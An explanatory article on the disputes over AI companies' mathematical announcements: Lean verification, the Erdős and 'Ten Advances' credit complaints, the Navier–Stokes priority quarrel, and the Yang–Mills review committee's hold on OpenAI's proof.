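AI companies have repeatedly run into trouble over their mathematical announcements, even though mathematics should be safer than most subjects to announce in a hurry. Anyone with enough training can check a proof without trusting the person who wrote it, and the companies now also have computers check many of their proofs. Most of the trouble has come from problems that a computer check doesn't cover.

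### What Lean checks

Most of these checks use Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write out a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program at Lean's core accepts each step only if it follows from the definitions, the earlier steps and a few standard axioms. If the program accepts the whole proof, the theorem, as written in Lean, is almost certainly true.

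However, the theorem as written in Lean may differ from the one in the press release. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to check that the formal statement is equivalent to what the mathematicians set out to prove. A mismatch can be easy to miss. In Lean's standard library, for example, any number divided by zero equals zero, so a carelessly written statement can be true for reasons unrelated to the intended problem. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which quickly exposes an extra assumption. Definitions take more expertise to check, but they are usually much shorter than the proof.

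Lean also can't show whether a theorem is new or whose ideas went into the proof. If a model copied a forgotten proof from a 1970s journal into Lean, the proof would still pass Lean's check. As TechSpot notes, Lean doesn't determine whether a result is important either.

The article that people read can contain mistakes that the formal proof does not. In 2023 the Fields Medalist Terence Tao found a mistake in one of his own papers while rewriting its argument in Lean. One of his formulas divided by zero in a special case, and he repaired the argument.

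### From the Olympiad to "Ten Advances"

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three former medalists had graded the answers for the company and awarded 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the contest's own graders had graded its model's answers.

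People involved in running the Olympiad said they had asked AI companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony so that the students would get the attention. OpenAI said it had spoken to one organizer, who asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI had not arranged official grading and may never have received the request to wait a week. It posted the model's solutions for anyone to check, and the dispute was about courtesy and official grading, not whether the solutions were right.

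The next announcement was wrong. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had found solutions other people had already published. Bloom's site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, so a problem listed there may already have been solved. The executive who made the claim deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

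Finding a forgotten solution is useful, and OpenAI could have announced that instead. Emailing Bloom before the announcement probably would have caught the mistake. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have, since the ten solutions could all have been correct.

OpenAI took more care with another Erdős problem in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 it stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements of points that exceed this limit. Nine mathematicians examined the argument, and Bloom co-authored the paper that verified it.

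Other researchers soon built on the result. Bloom and three colleagues, for example, showed that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for real numbers.

The May release still did not explain how OpenAI had obtained the result. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist of computing at Leiden University, complained in a press report quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026) that the public got "a flashy promotional video" while OpenAI disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts or training data. Ochigame had helped write the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians published that June with recommendations for mathematicians, institutions and policymakers. Michael Harris (2026), who also helped write the declaration, described in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* a worry that company publicity, repeated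 uncritically in the press, gives a distorted picture of what mathematics is for. Journal editors, meanwhile, were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American.

Around August 1, OpenAI announced ten results at once, all produced by an internal version of its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the articles with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean version of each proof. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Outsiders therefore could not tell how often the model had failed, a problem that also arises with unregistered drug trials.

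Within days, mathematicians complained about two of the ten results, as described in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016 and that OpenAI's paper presented as original. He called the failure to cite earlier work systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

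The other complaint concerned groups, a basic kind of object in algebra. A group is called sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. OpenAI's model built one that is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

Miller objected to the paper itself. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper, but blamed "the big PR machine" for the announcement. OpenAI originally stated in the announcement that there had been no progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought the field was making no progress. This resembles the exaggeration the Cardiff group looked for in press releases. OpenAI later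 changed the wording. It told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and planned small updates to the paper that week.

### The race to Navier–Stokes

The largest dispute began a month later, over equations that describe how fluids move. With the viscosity, or internal friction, set to 1, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇·u = 0.

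Here u is the fluid's velocity and p its pressure. The term Δu represents friction, which tends to smooth the motion, and f is an outside force such as the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

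In his official description of the problem, Charles Fefferman of Princeton gives four statements and asks for a proof of any one. In statements A and B, flows with no outside force stay smooth. In C and D, a flow can break down even though it starts smoothly and any force on it is smooth. A proof of C or D may therefore use a force, although most experts think of the problem without one.

By 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had shown that solutions to a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up when a rough force acts on the fluid. They built such a solution by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, spent about a year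 privately trying to make the combined force smooth, with help from both companies' models.

The table combines their dates, mostly from Buckmaster's account, with those in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The date of the first public rumor comes from *A Modest Proposal* (2026), a post on Peter Woit's blog at Columbia University.

| Date in 2026 | Event | According to |
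|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge get a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations | Buckmaster |
| August 22 | Lean accepts their Euler proof, and they start turning it into something readable | Buckmaster |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumors that somebody has solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and starts its own attempt | OpenAI |
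| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge will soon post work in this area | Buckmaster |
| September 4 | The first public rumor Woit could find appears online | Woit |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started | OpenAI |
| September 6 | Lean accepts the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, speaks with Buckmaster | Both sides |
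| September 7, 11:58 p.m. | Buckmaster posts three papers with Alpöge, and a statement accusing OpenAI | Public record |
| September 8 | OpenAI briefs reporters and publishes its proof. Bubeck and Sam Altman reply to Buckmaster on X | Public record |

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. It gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and assigned some agents easier questions. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, and staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

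According to TNW, OpenAI described the result on a press call before it had published the proof. Reporters could ask about the quarrel, but they had no proof to show an expert. When Scientific American reached Córdoba, whose method was at the center of the story, he could say only that "if it's done, that will be a big surprise for us". Buckmaster and Alpöge had already posted proofs that anyone could check with Lean.

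### What is documented and what is disputed

Bubeck replied to Buckmaster the same day, and Altman backed him. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives the most detailed account of Bubeck's side. No independent party has examined the private calls.

| Question | Buckmaster | OpenAI or Bubeck | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the pair's work influence OpenAI's proof? | OpenAI turned to the forced problem after hearing about their progress | No researcher or agent saw their work before they released it | Rumors prompted OpenAI's attempt. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products improved its models |
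| How much did people guide the agents? | More than OpenAI first told him | Very little, and the staff lacked the expertise to help with the mathematics | Staff moved agents between problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed ideas from group to group |
| Did Bubeck want Alpöge removed as an author? | Yes, he asked for it twice | Never from Alpöge's own work, but an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's proof | Bubeck's first text to Alpöge offered the academic credit to both men |
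| Did Bubeck threaten Buckmaster's career? | Yes | No. He chose his words badly after Buckmaster threatened to go to the press, and took them back at once | Bubeck admits making a remark about risking a career, and has apologized |

Buckmaster's and Bubeck's accounts of authorship conflict less than they seem to. Buckmaster describes an offer to write up OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof without Alpöge, while Bubeck denies trying to take Alpöge's name off the pair's own, separate paper. By both accounts, OpenAI did not want an Anthropic employee as an author of its result.

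OpenAI's own description of the human guidance supports Buckmaster more than Bubeck's first message did. Choosing which problem to pursue and passing the most useful ideas between groups of agents are real contributions, even if nobody on the staff did any fluid dynamics.

Whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's work influenced OpenAI's is much harder to settle. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while its Euler proof used a completely different one. Altman thought the approaches looked different. A similar method would be weak evidence of a leak, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout the project,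 so training on that data could have helped the agents without anyone looking at it. TNW suggests that the agents' logs and the data terms of the pair's accounts would help settle the question.

Altman wrote that OpenAI acted on "rumors on the internet". But the attempt started 88 hours before September 5, on September 1 or early on September 2, at least two days before the first public rumor Woit could find. Woit may have missed an earlier one. If OpenAI heard the rumor privately, it might have learned more than that somebody had succeeded, such as the method.

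Disputes like this are older than AI. The mathematician Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, recalled somebody describing a problem and an approach to a researcher elsewhere, who soon posted a similar result. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Madison Mills, 2026) points out that a company selling research tools to scientists can now spend millions of dollars competing with them.

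### Where the proof stands now

The proof of OpenAI's theorem was verified in Lean before the announcement, but the manuscript was 166 pages long and few people could follow it at first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, noted in September that the first two outside papers about the result accepted it without checking the proof.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai did the most to change that. They wrote *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) to give "a readable and accessible version" of half of OpenAI's argument, and claimed no original contribution. A second part (2026) covered the rest. On November 27, 80 days after the announcement, they published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a complete proof of their own that keeps two of OpenAI's main ideas and replaces several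 stages of the construction.

Their version also shows how the blowup behaves. The fluid starts at rest, and at time *t*, close to the blowup at *t* = 1, its top speed is at least

c(1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2),

where c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number smaller than 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks to a hundredth of what it was, this minimum grows slightly more than tenfold. The fluid's total energy of motion nevertheless stays bounded, because the fast region shrinks as it speeds up.

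Some experts still doubt that this is the problem they cared about. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that the method depends on the outside force, which many mathematicians had left out because they assumed it made no difference. The kind of force matters too. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) examines flows with some of the same features and finds conditions under which they don't blow up when the force is analytic, which is stricter than smooth. Lei and Ren cite a later announcement by Alpöge and Buckmaster of a blowup with no force, which would answer the objection.

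OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute can consider a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A decision is therefore unlikely before late 2028.

### How mathematicians responded

The first institutional response was mostly positive. On September 10, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and joined in celebrating it. It also called the use of a model that outsiders can't access a major problem, and described the solution as closely related to a strategy of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI's paper cites their work, but the main text of its announcement names Buckmaster and Alpöge and none of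 these three. The publicity for the soficity result also left out credit that the paper gave.

A day later, 25 Fields medalists published a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) announced on Mastodon. It describes a "severe misalignment" between the aims of AI companies and those of mathematics. The medalists see solving problems as a means to human understanding, and they argue that mass-producing answers could damage the culture that turns answers into understanding. According to Sizov's (2026) Ukrainian article *OpenAI's Feud with Mathematicians Escalates*, they also complained that companies often announce solutions in haste, without time to write them up properly, separate out the new ideas or cite earlier work.

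Tao's signature drew attention because he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao now had mixed feelings about the video and thought the situation had become much worse.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at Cambridge, explains his decision in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from working on problems they never solve. He objects mainly to the claim that understanding is the goal and problem-solving only a tool. He thinks mathematicians range from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who, like him, want understanding largely because it helps them solve problems. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong, and he feared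 a bitter split.

Gowers also disclosed that OpenAI had given him free access to some models, usually a few days before release, but had never paid him. Mike Ananny proposed this kind of disclosure for academics who get early access to embargoed material. Tao posted Gowers's essay on his own blog too, so the disagreement had not yet become the split Gowers feared.

Woit proposed that anyone who publishes a proof found by AI agents should also publish the prompts, the training data and the dates, much as experimental scientists describe their equipment. Some of his readers objected that nobody asks human mathematicians how an idea came to them, and that a proof checked by computer is already easier to verify than most. Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to be able to understand the new tools, and was not asking for reproducibility. He thought the records would also help settle who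 was first. A group formed to advise OpenAI on its mathematical releases asked for similar details, and also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

Suspicion spread to other results. *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn't use their work* reports that Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper behind the soficity result, asked whether his and his colleagues' conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to OpenAI's work. No public evidence shows that they did. But OpenAI said it couldn't rule out such a contribution in the case of Buckmaster and Alpöge, which made the question reasonable for anyone who had typed unpublished ideas into its products.

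In October, OpenAI released more than 700 files with results on over 370 problems, and mathematicians called for a boycott of the company, according to Mathrubhumi's Malayalam article *More Than 370 Mathematical Problems Solved* (2026). The boycott call was linked to the Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had launched the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement. The French article *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* reports that more than a thousand mathematicians pledged not to work for AI companies and to avoid using their models in research.

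A boycott would cost OpenAI little in sales, because mathematicians are a tiny share of its customers, but it could make the company's announcements worse. Bloom and his colleagues improved the May release by examining the proof. If people like them refuse to take part, OpenAI will have fewer ways to find out whose work it has left out.

### What the hurry damaged

The race most clearly harmed the writing. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a checked Euler proof by August 22 and wanted weeks to make it readable. They published early because OpenAI had heard about their work, and Buckmaster apologized that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI published its own long proof three days after its agents found it, and outsiders did much of the work to make it readable.

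Mathematicians criticized the unit-distance, "Ten Advances" and Navier–Stokes results on various grounds, but did not show that any of the main theorems was false. Buckmaster and Alpöge also believed they had a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but held it back, even that September weekend, because Lean had not finished checking it. No similar check made anyone wait until the article was clear and its list of sources complete.

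The October 2025 Erdős claim fits this pattern awkwardly. It was false to say that nobody had solved the problems before, because the solutions had come from the literature. Anyone who believed the claim got the wrong idea of what the model could do. If correctness includes every factual claim in an announcement, then haste damaged correctness too.

Tao was not racing anyone, but he still missed his mistake until he tried to write the argument in Lean. Hurried articles, partly written by models, probably contain more such errors. Nobody seems to have counted them, and with more than 700 files in a single release, most will get few careful readers. An error in an article matters little for the theorem if the Lean version is sound, but it can mislead someone who tries to reuse the argument.

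More time would not have fixed every problem. OpenAI's decisions to withhold prompts and use a private model were unrelated to a deadline. Miller thinks the missing citations are systematic, and a model that doesn't track where its ideas came from will omit them however long the work takes. But people can search for sources if they have time, and outside specialists can tell them where to look. OpenAI later gave its Yang–Mills proof to a committee of outside experts.

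The good record on correctness also depends on a filter that most AI research lacks. A company that finds a gap in a proof can drop it privately, so the public mostly sees proofs that passed. No program can check in the same way whether a benchmark score or a safety test supports the claim a company bases on it. If the two companies had raced to announce that kind of result, haste could have produced a false result as well as a badly written paper.

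## Holding a result for review: the Yang–Mills proof

On October 26, 2026, seven weeks after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI tried a slower way of releasing research. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three results, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to understand the results and advise on their release. The physics group decided to check the proof before letting anyone else read it.

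That result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe every force except gravity. Physicists get reliable predictions from it with approximations and simulations, but nobody had proved that the full theory satisfies a consistent set of axioms. OpenAI's model proved this in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) for "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which includes force-carrying particles but not matter.

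This settles half of another million-dollar Clay Mathematics Institute problem. The other half, which is still open, is to prove that there is a "mass gap", a number Δ > 0 such that every state other than empty space has at least Δ more energy than empty space.

OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to pure Yang–Mills theory, and of a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and the forces between them except gravity. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the existence of the pure theory as a subproblem of this wider claim.

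### The committee

OpenAI approached David Gross, a permanent member of the Kavli Institute in Santa Barbara, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that Yang–Mills forces weaken at short distances. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physics blog post, interprets this as seeking the approval of a preeminent theoretical physicist. Gross then recruited four others. Arthur Jaffe, a leader in making such theories mathematically rigorous, co-wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem. Michael Douglas has followed progress on it for 20 years. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are physicists known for their mathematical skill.

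OpenAI therefore chose the chair but not the other members. The committee says it neither expected nor sought OpenAI's approach. In its statements of November 3 and 25, it didn't say whether OpenAI paid anyone or gave members special access to its models. Gowers disclosed this in his own case. The committee also publicly criticized OpenAI's work, which is some evidence of its independence.

According to a column on the Chinese site DoNews (2026), the shepherds' job was to understand and verify the proofs, explain them, check that they credited earlier work, and decide how to make the material public. The last duty is unusual, because a journal's reviewers can recommend rejecting a paper but can't stop its authors from posting it online.

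In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) promised to announce every release a full day in advance, and attached a list of their other rules and procedures to that statement. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not only to OpenAI.

### Thirty days

The committee issued four statements between OpenAI's announcement and the release of the last files.

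| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 26 | OpenAI announces the result. |
| Late October | In its first statement, the committee says it will check the material before distributing it. |
| November 3 | In its second statement, the committee says it is comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It hopes to release that proof the following week. |
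| November 9 | The committee gives a day's notice of the release. |
| November 10 | The Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory appears on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Other material remains private. |
| November 25 | In its fourth statement, the committee defends the hold, ends it and releases everything it still has. |

The public therefore waited 15 days for the first proof and 30 days for the rest. On November 5, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians were pressuring the committee and that 1,147 pages would have to wait until after the Lean version.

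### What the committee found

OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the committee found it "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

A theorem can be too weak in this way and still be correct. For example, a proof might show only that a quantum theory satisfying the usual axioms exists in four dimensions. Physicists have known such theories for decades, including some in which particles don't interact. To show that a theory is Yang–Mills theory, a proof must establish something these examples lack. The Clay Institute's description requires, for instance, that the theory behave at short distances as physicists' standard calculations predict.

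The 4 gravitons blogger had not expected AI to solve this problem soon, because it seemed partly social. One person could be convinced they had a solution while another was equally convinced it was unsatisfactory. The committee's work supports this view even though OpenAI's construction survived, because computers could check the proof but five physicists still had to decide which theorem would count as a solution.

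The hold probably prevented a false alarm. The theorem needed strengthening, but the construction was sound. If OpenAI had posted the files on October 26, specialists might have spotted the weak theorem within days, and some news stories would have reported a hole in the proof. Instead, outsiders could read the committee's assessment when they first saw the Lean proof.

The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which it depends. Mathematicians had made the same complaint about two of the "Ten Advances" in August. This time the criticism came from a group that OpenAI had asked for help and that also endorsed the theorem. OpenAI had announced the result a month before the fourth statement, so early readers had no way to know about the missing credit.

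By November 25, the committee had checked only the first of OpenAI's submissions. It released the others unchanged that day, marked each as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about.

A critic objected to one of the wider claims the same day, calling OpenAI's description of a "unified completion of the Standard Model" "simply fraudulent" in a comment quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). According to the comment, the construction lacks both the Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles such as electrons their mass, and the process by which the symmetry of a unified theory breaks down into the separate forces we observe.

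"Fraudulent" implies an intention to deceive, which a missing Higgs field doesn't prove. But if the critic is right about the physics, the omission is a more serious version of the fault in the first theorem, because even a valid proof would establish something other than what OpenAI announced. A review before the announcement should catch this kind of fault.

### The case against a secret proof

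Numerama's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) reports weeks of frustration among mathematicians before the first release. OpenAI had announced that a famous problem was half solved, but specialists had nothing to examine or build on.

The hold was especially hard on competitors. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, had been using AI on the same problem and had posted unfinished work online. By OpenAI's rough timeline, it had its result before they posted. While the proof was private, outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for what it had finished and when. Sussman and Alpöge also couldn't find out whether OpenAI had used an approach like theirs.

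A hold also gives the reviewers an advantage. Five physicists could study a major new construction for weeks while everyone else waited, and they could have started work on its consequences. Nothing suggests that they did so. But Mike Ananny's concern about companies giving selected scholars early access applies here, and these scholars also decided when others would get access.

The usual argument for review before release is that it keeps wrong results from spreading. Critics could fairly point out that this argument is weaker when a computer can check the proof. The committee replied that the harder question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Douglas and colleagues concluded that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period and then release it with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They compared this to arXiv, which holds papers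 for a few days while moderators look at them.

The committee's hold differed from arXiv moderation in an important way, because the Yang–Mills proof was already news. The public usually hasn't heard of a paper while it waits for arXiv's moderators, so nobody is relying on it. The committee's hold also had no fixed end date. On November 3, the committee could say only that it hoped to release the first proof the following week.

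The committee accepted part of the objection. It wrote that the group applying a policy of delay should not also set the policy, and that physicists should first discuss the matter openly, preferably through a professional society. Until they do, the committee will release whatever it receives without delay.

The committee concluded that holds are useful but that it should stop using them. These conclusions are consistent because the first concerns whether a hold improves a release, and the second concerns who has the authority to impose one. A group with private access to a result can always think of one more thing to check, and its members may benefit from the extra time. A limit set by someone else would protect outsiders from repeated delays and reviewers from the suspicion that they were prolonging the hold for their own benefit.

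The committee has also offered to review other people's work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and has received several submissions. Submitters can publish whenever they like, which is better than the arrangement for OpenAI's proof because a slow review can't keep the work from readers.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI took a different approach to the computer science result it announced on October 26, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* true-or-false unknowns and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to determine whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis is that for some δ > 0, no method can solve every puzzle in 2^(δn) steps. A disproof has to show that for every δ > 0, however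 small, some method can.

OpenAI made the materials for this result public at once, so its outside reviewers could work while everyone else read the same files.

| | Yang–Mills | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Had to take the claim on trust for 15 days, then got the first proof with an expert assessment | Could examine the proof immediately, but without a finished outside review to guide them |
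| Reviewers | Could correct the test before others saw it, but had less outside help and faced pressure to publish | Could use what other readers found, but any early mistake would be public |
| OpenAI | Got publicity on the first day, with little risk that an outsider would refute the proof that week | Got publicity on the first day, with the risk of an immediate public refutation |

Publishing at once looks like the better default when readers can easily interpret the claim. Specialists already agree on what 3-SAT is and how to count steps, although a formal version of the claim still needs care. With Yang–Mills theory, deciding what the theorem should be was a large part of the work, so readers had more to gain from an expert's account.

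This difference between the problems also limits the comparison. If reviewers of one proof found more faults or finished sooner, the cause might be the subject, the length of the proof or the people involved, rather than the decision to hold it. The two cases also can't show whether outsiders would have found the weak Yang–Mills theorem as quickly as the committee did.

OpenAI could run a much better test, since it released results on more than 370 problems in October alone. It could take 40 results of similar difficulty from a future batch, hold a random half for a two-week review and release the rest immediately, publicizing neither group until the two weeks were over. Outside mathematicians could then count the errors and missing citations that remained in each group's papers when the publicity began.

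### Publicity before checking

Under a journal embargo, reviewers finish before reporters see the paper, and reporters can read it before the public hears about it. OpenAI reversed this order with the Yang–Mills proof. The public heard about the proof first, the committee finished its first check about two weeks later, and outside experts could read it only after that. OpenAI had done much the same with Navier–Stokes in September, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes.

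In its October post, OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". That description is reasonable for long, machine-written proofs that few people have read. But the same post calls the results "new discoveries", and readers will expect somebody to have already checked a discovery.

The early publicity also made the review harder. If nobody had known about the proof, the committee could have spent a month on it without frustrating anyone. Instead, it had to defend the delay while still checking definitions, and it released most of the material without an assessment.

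OpenAI could have given Gross's committee the files in October and delayed its announcement until November 10, when the Lean proof and the assessment were ready. It would have lost 15 days of publicity and risked letting Sussman and Alpöge announce first. But it could have protected its claim to priority by publishing a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but would no longer match the files if anyone changed them.

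The news might still have leaked, as rumors did before the Navier–Stokes announcement. OpenAI could then have confirmed that a committee was reviewing a proof, without presenting the result as established.

An announcement on November 10 would also have been more modest. The committee had checked only the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, so OpenAI would have had to leave out the Standard Model or say that no outsider had assessed that part.
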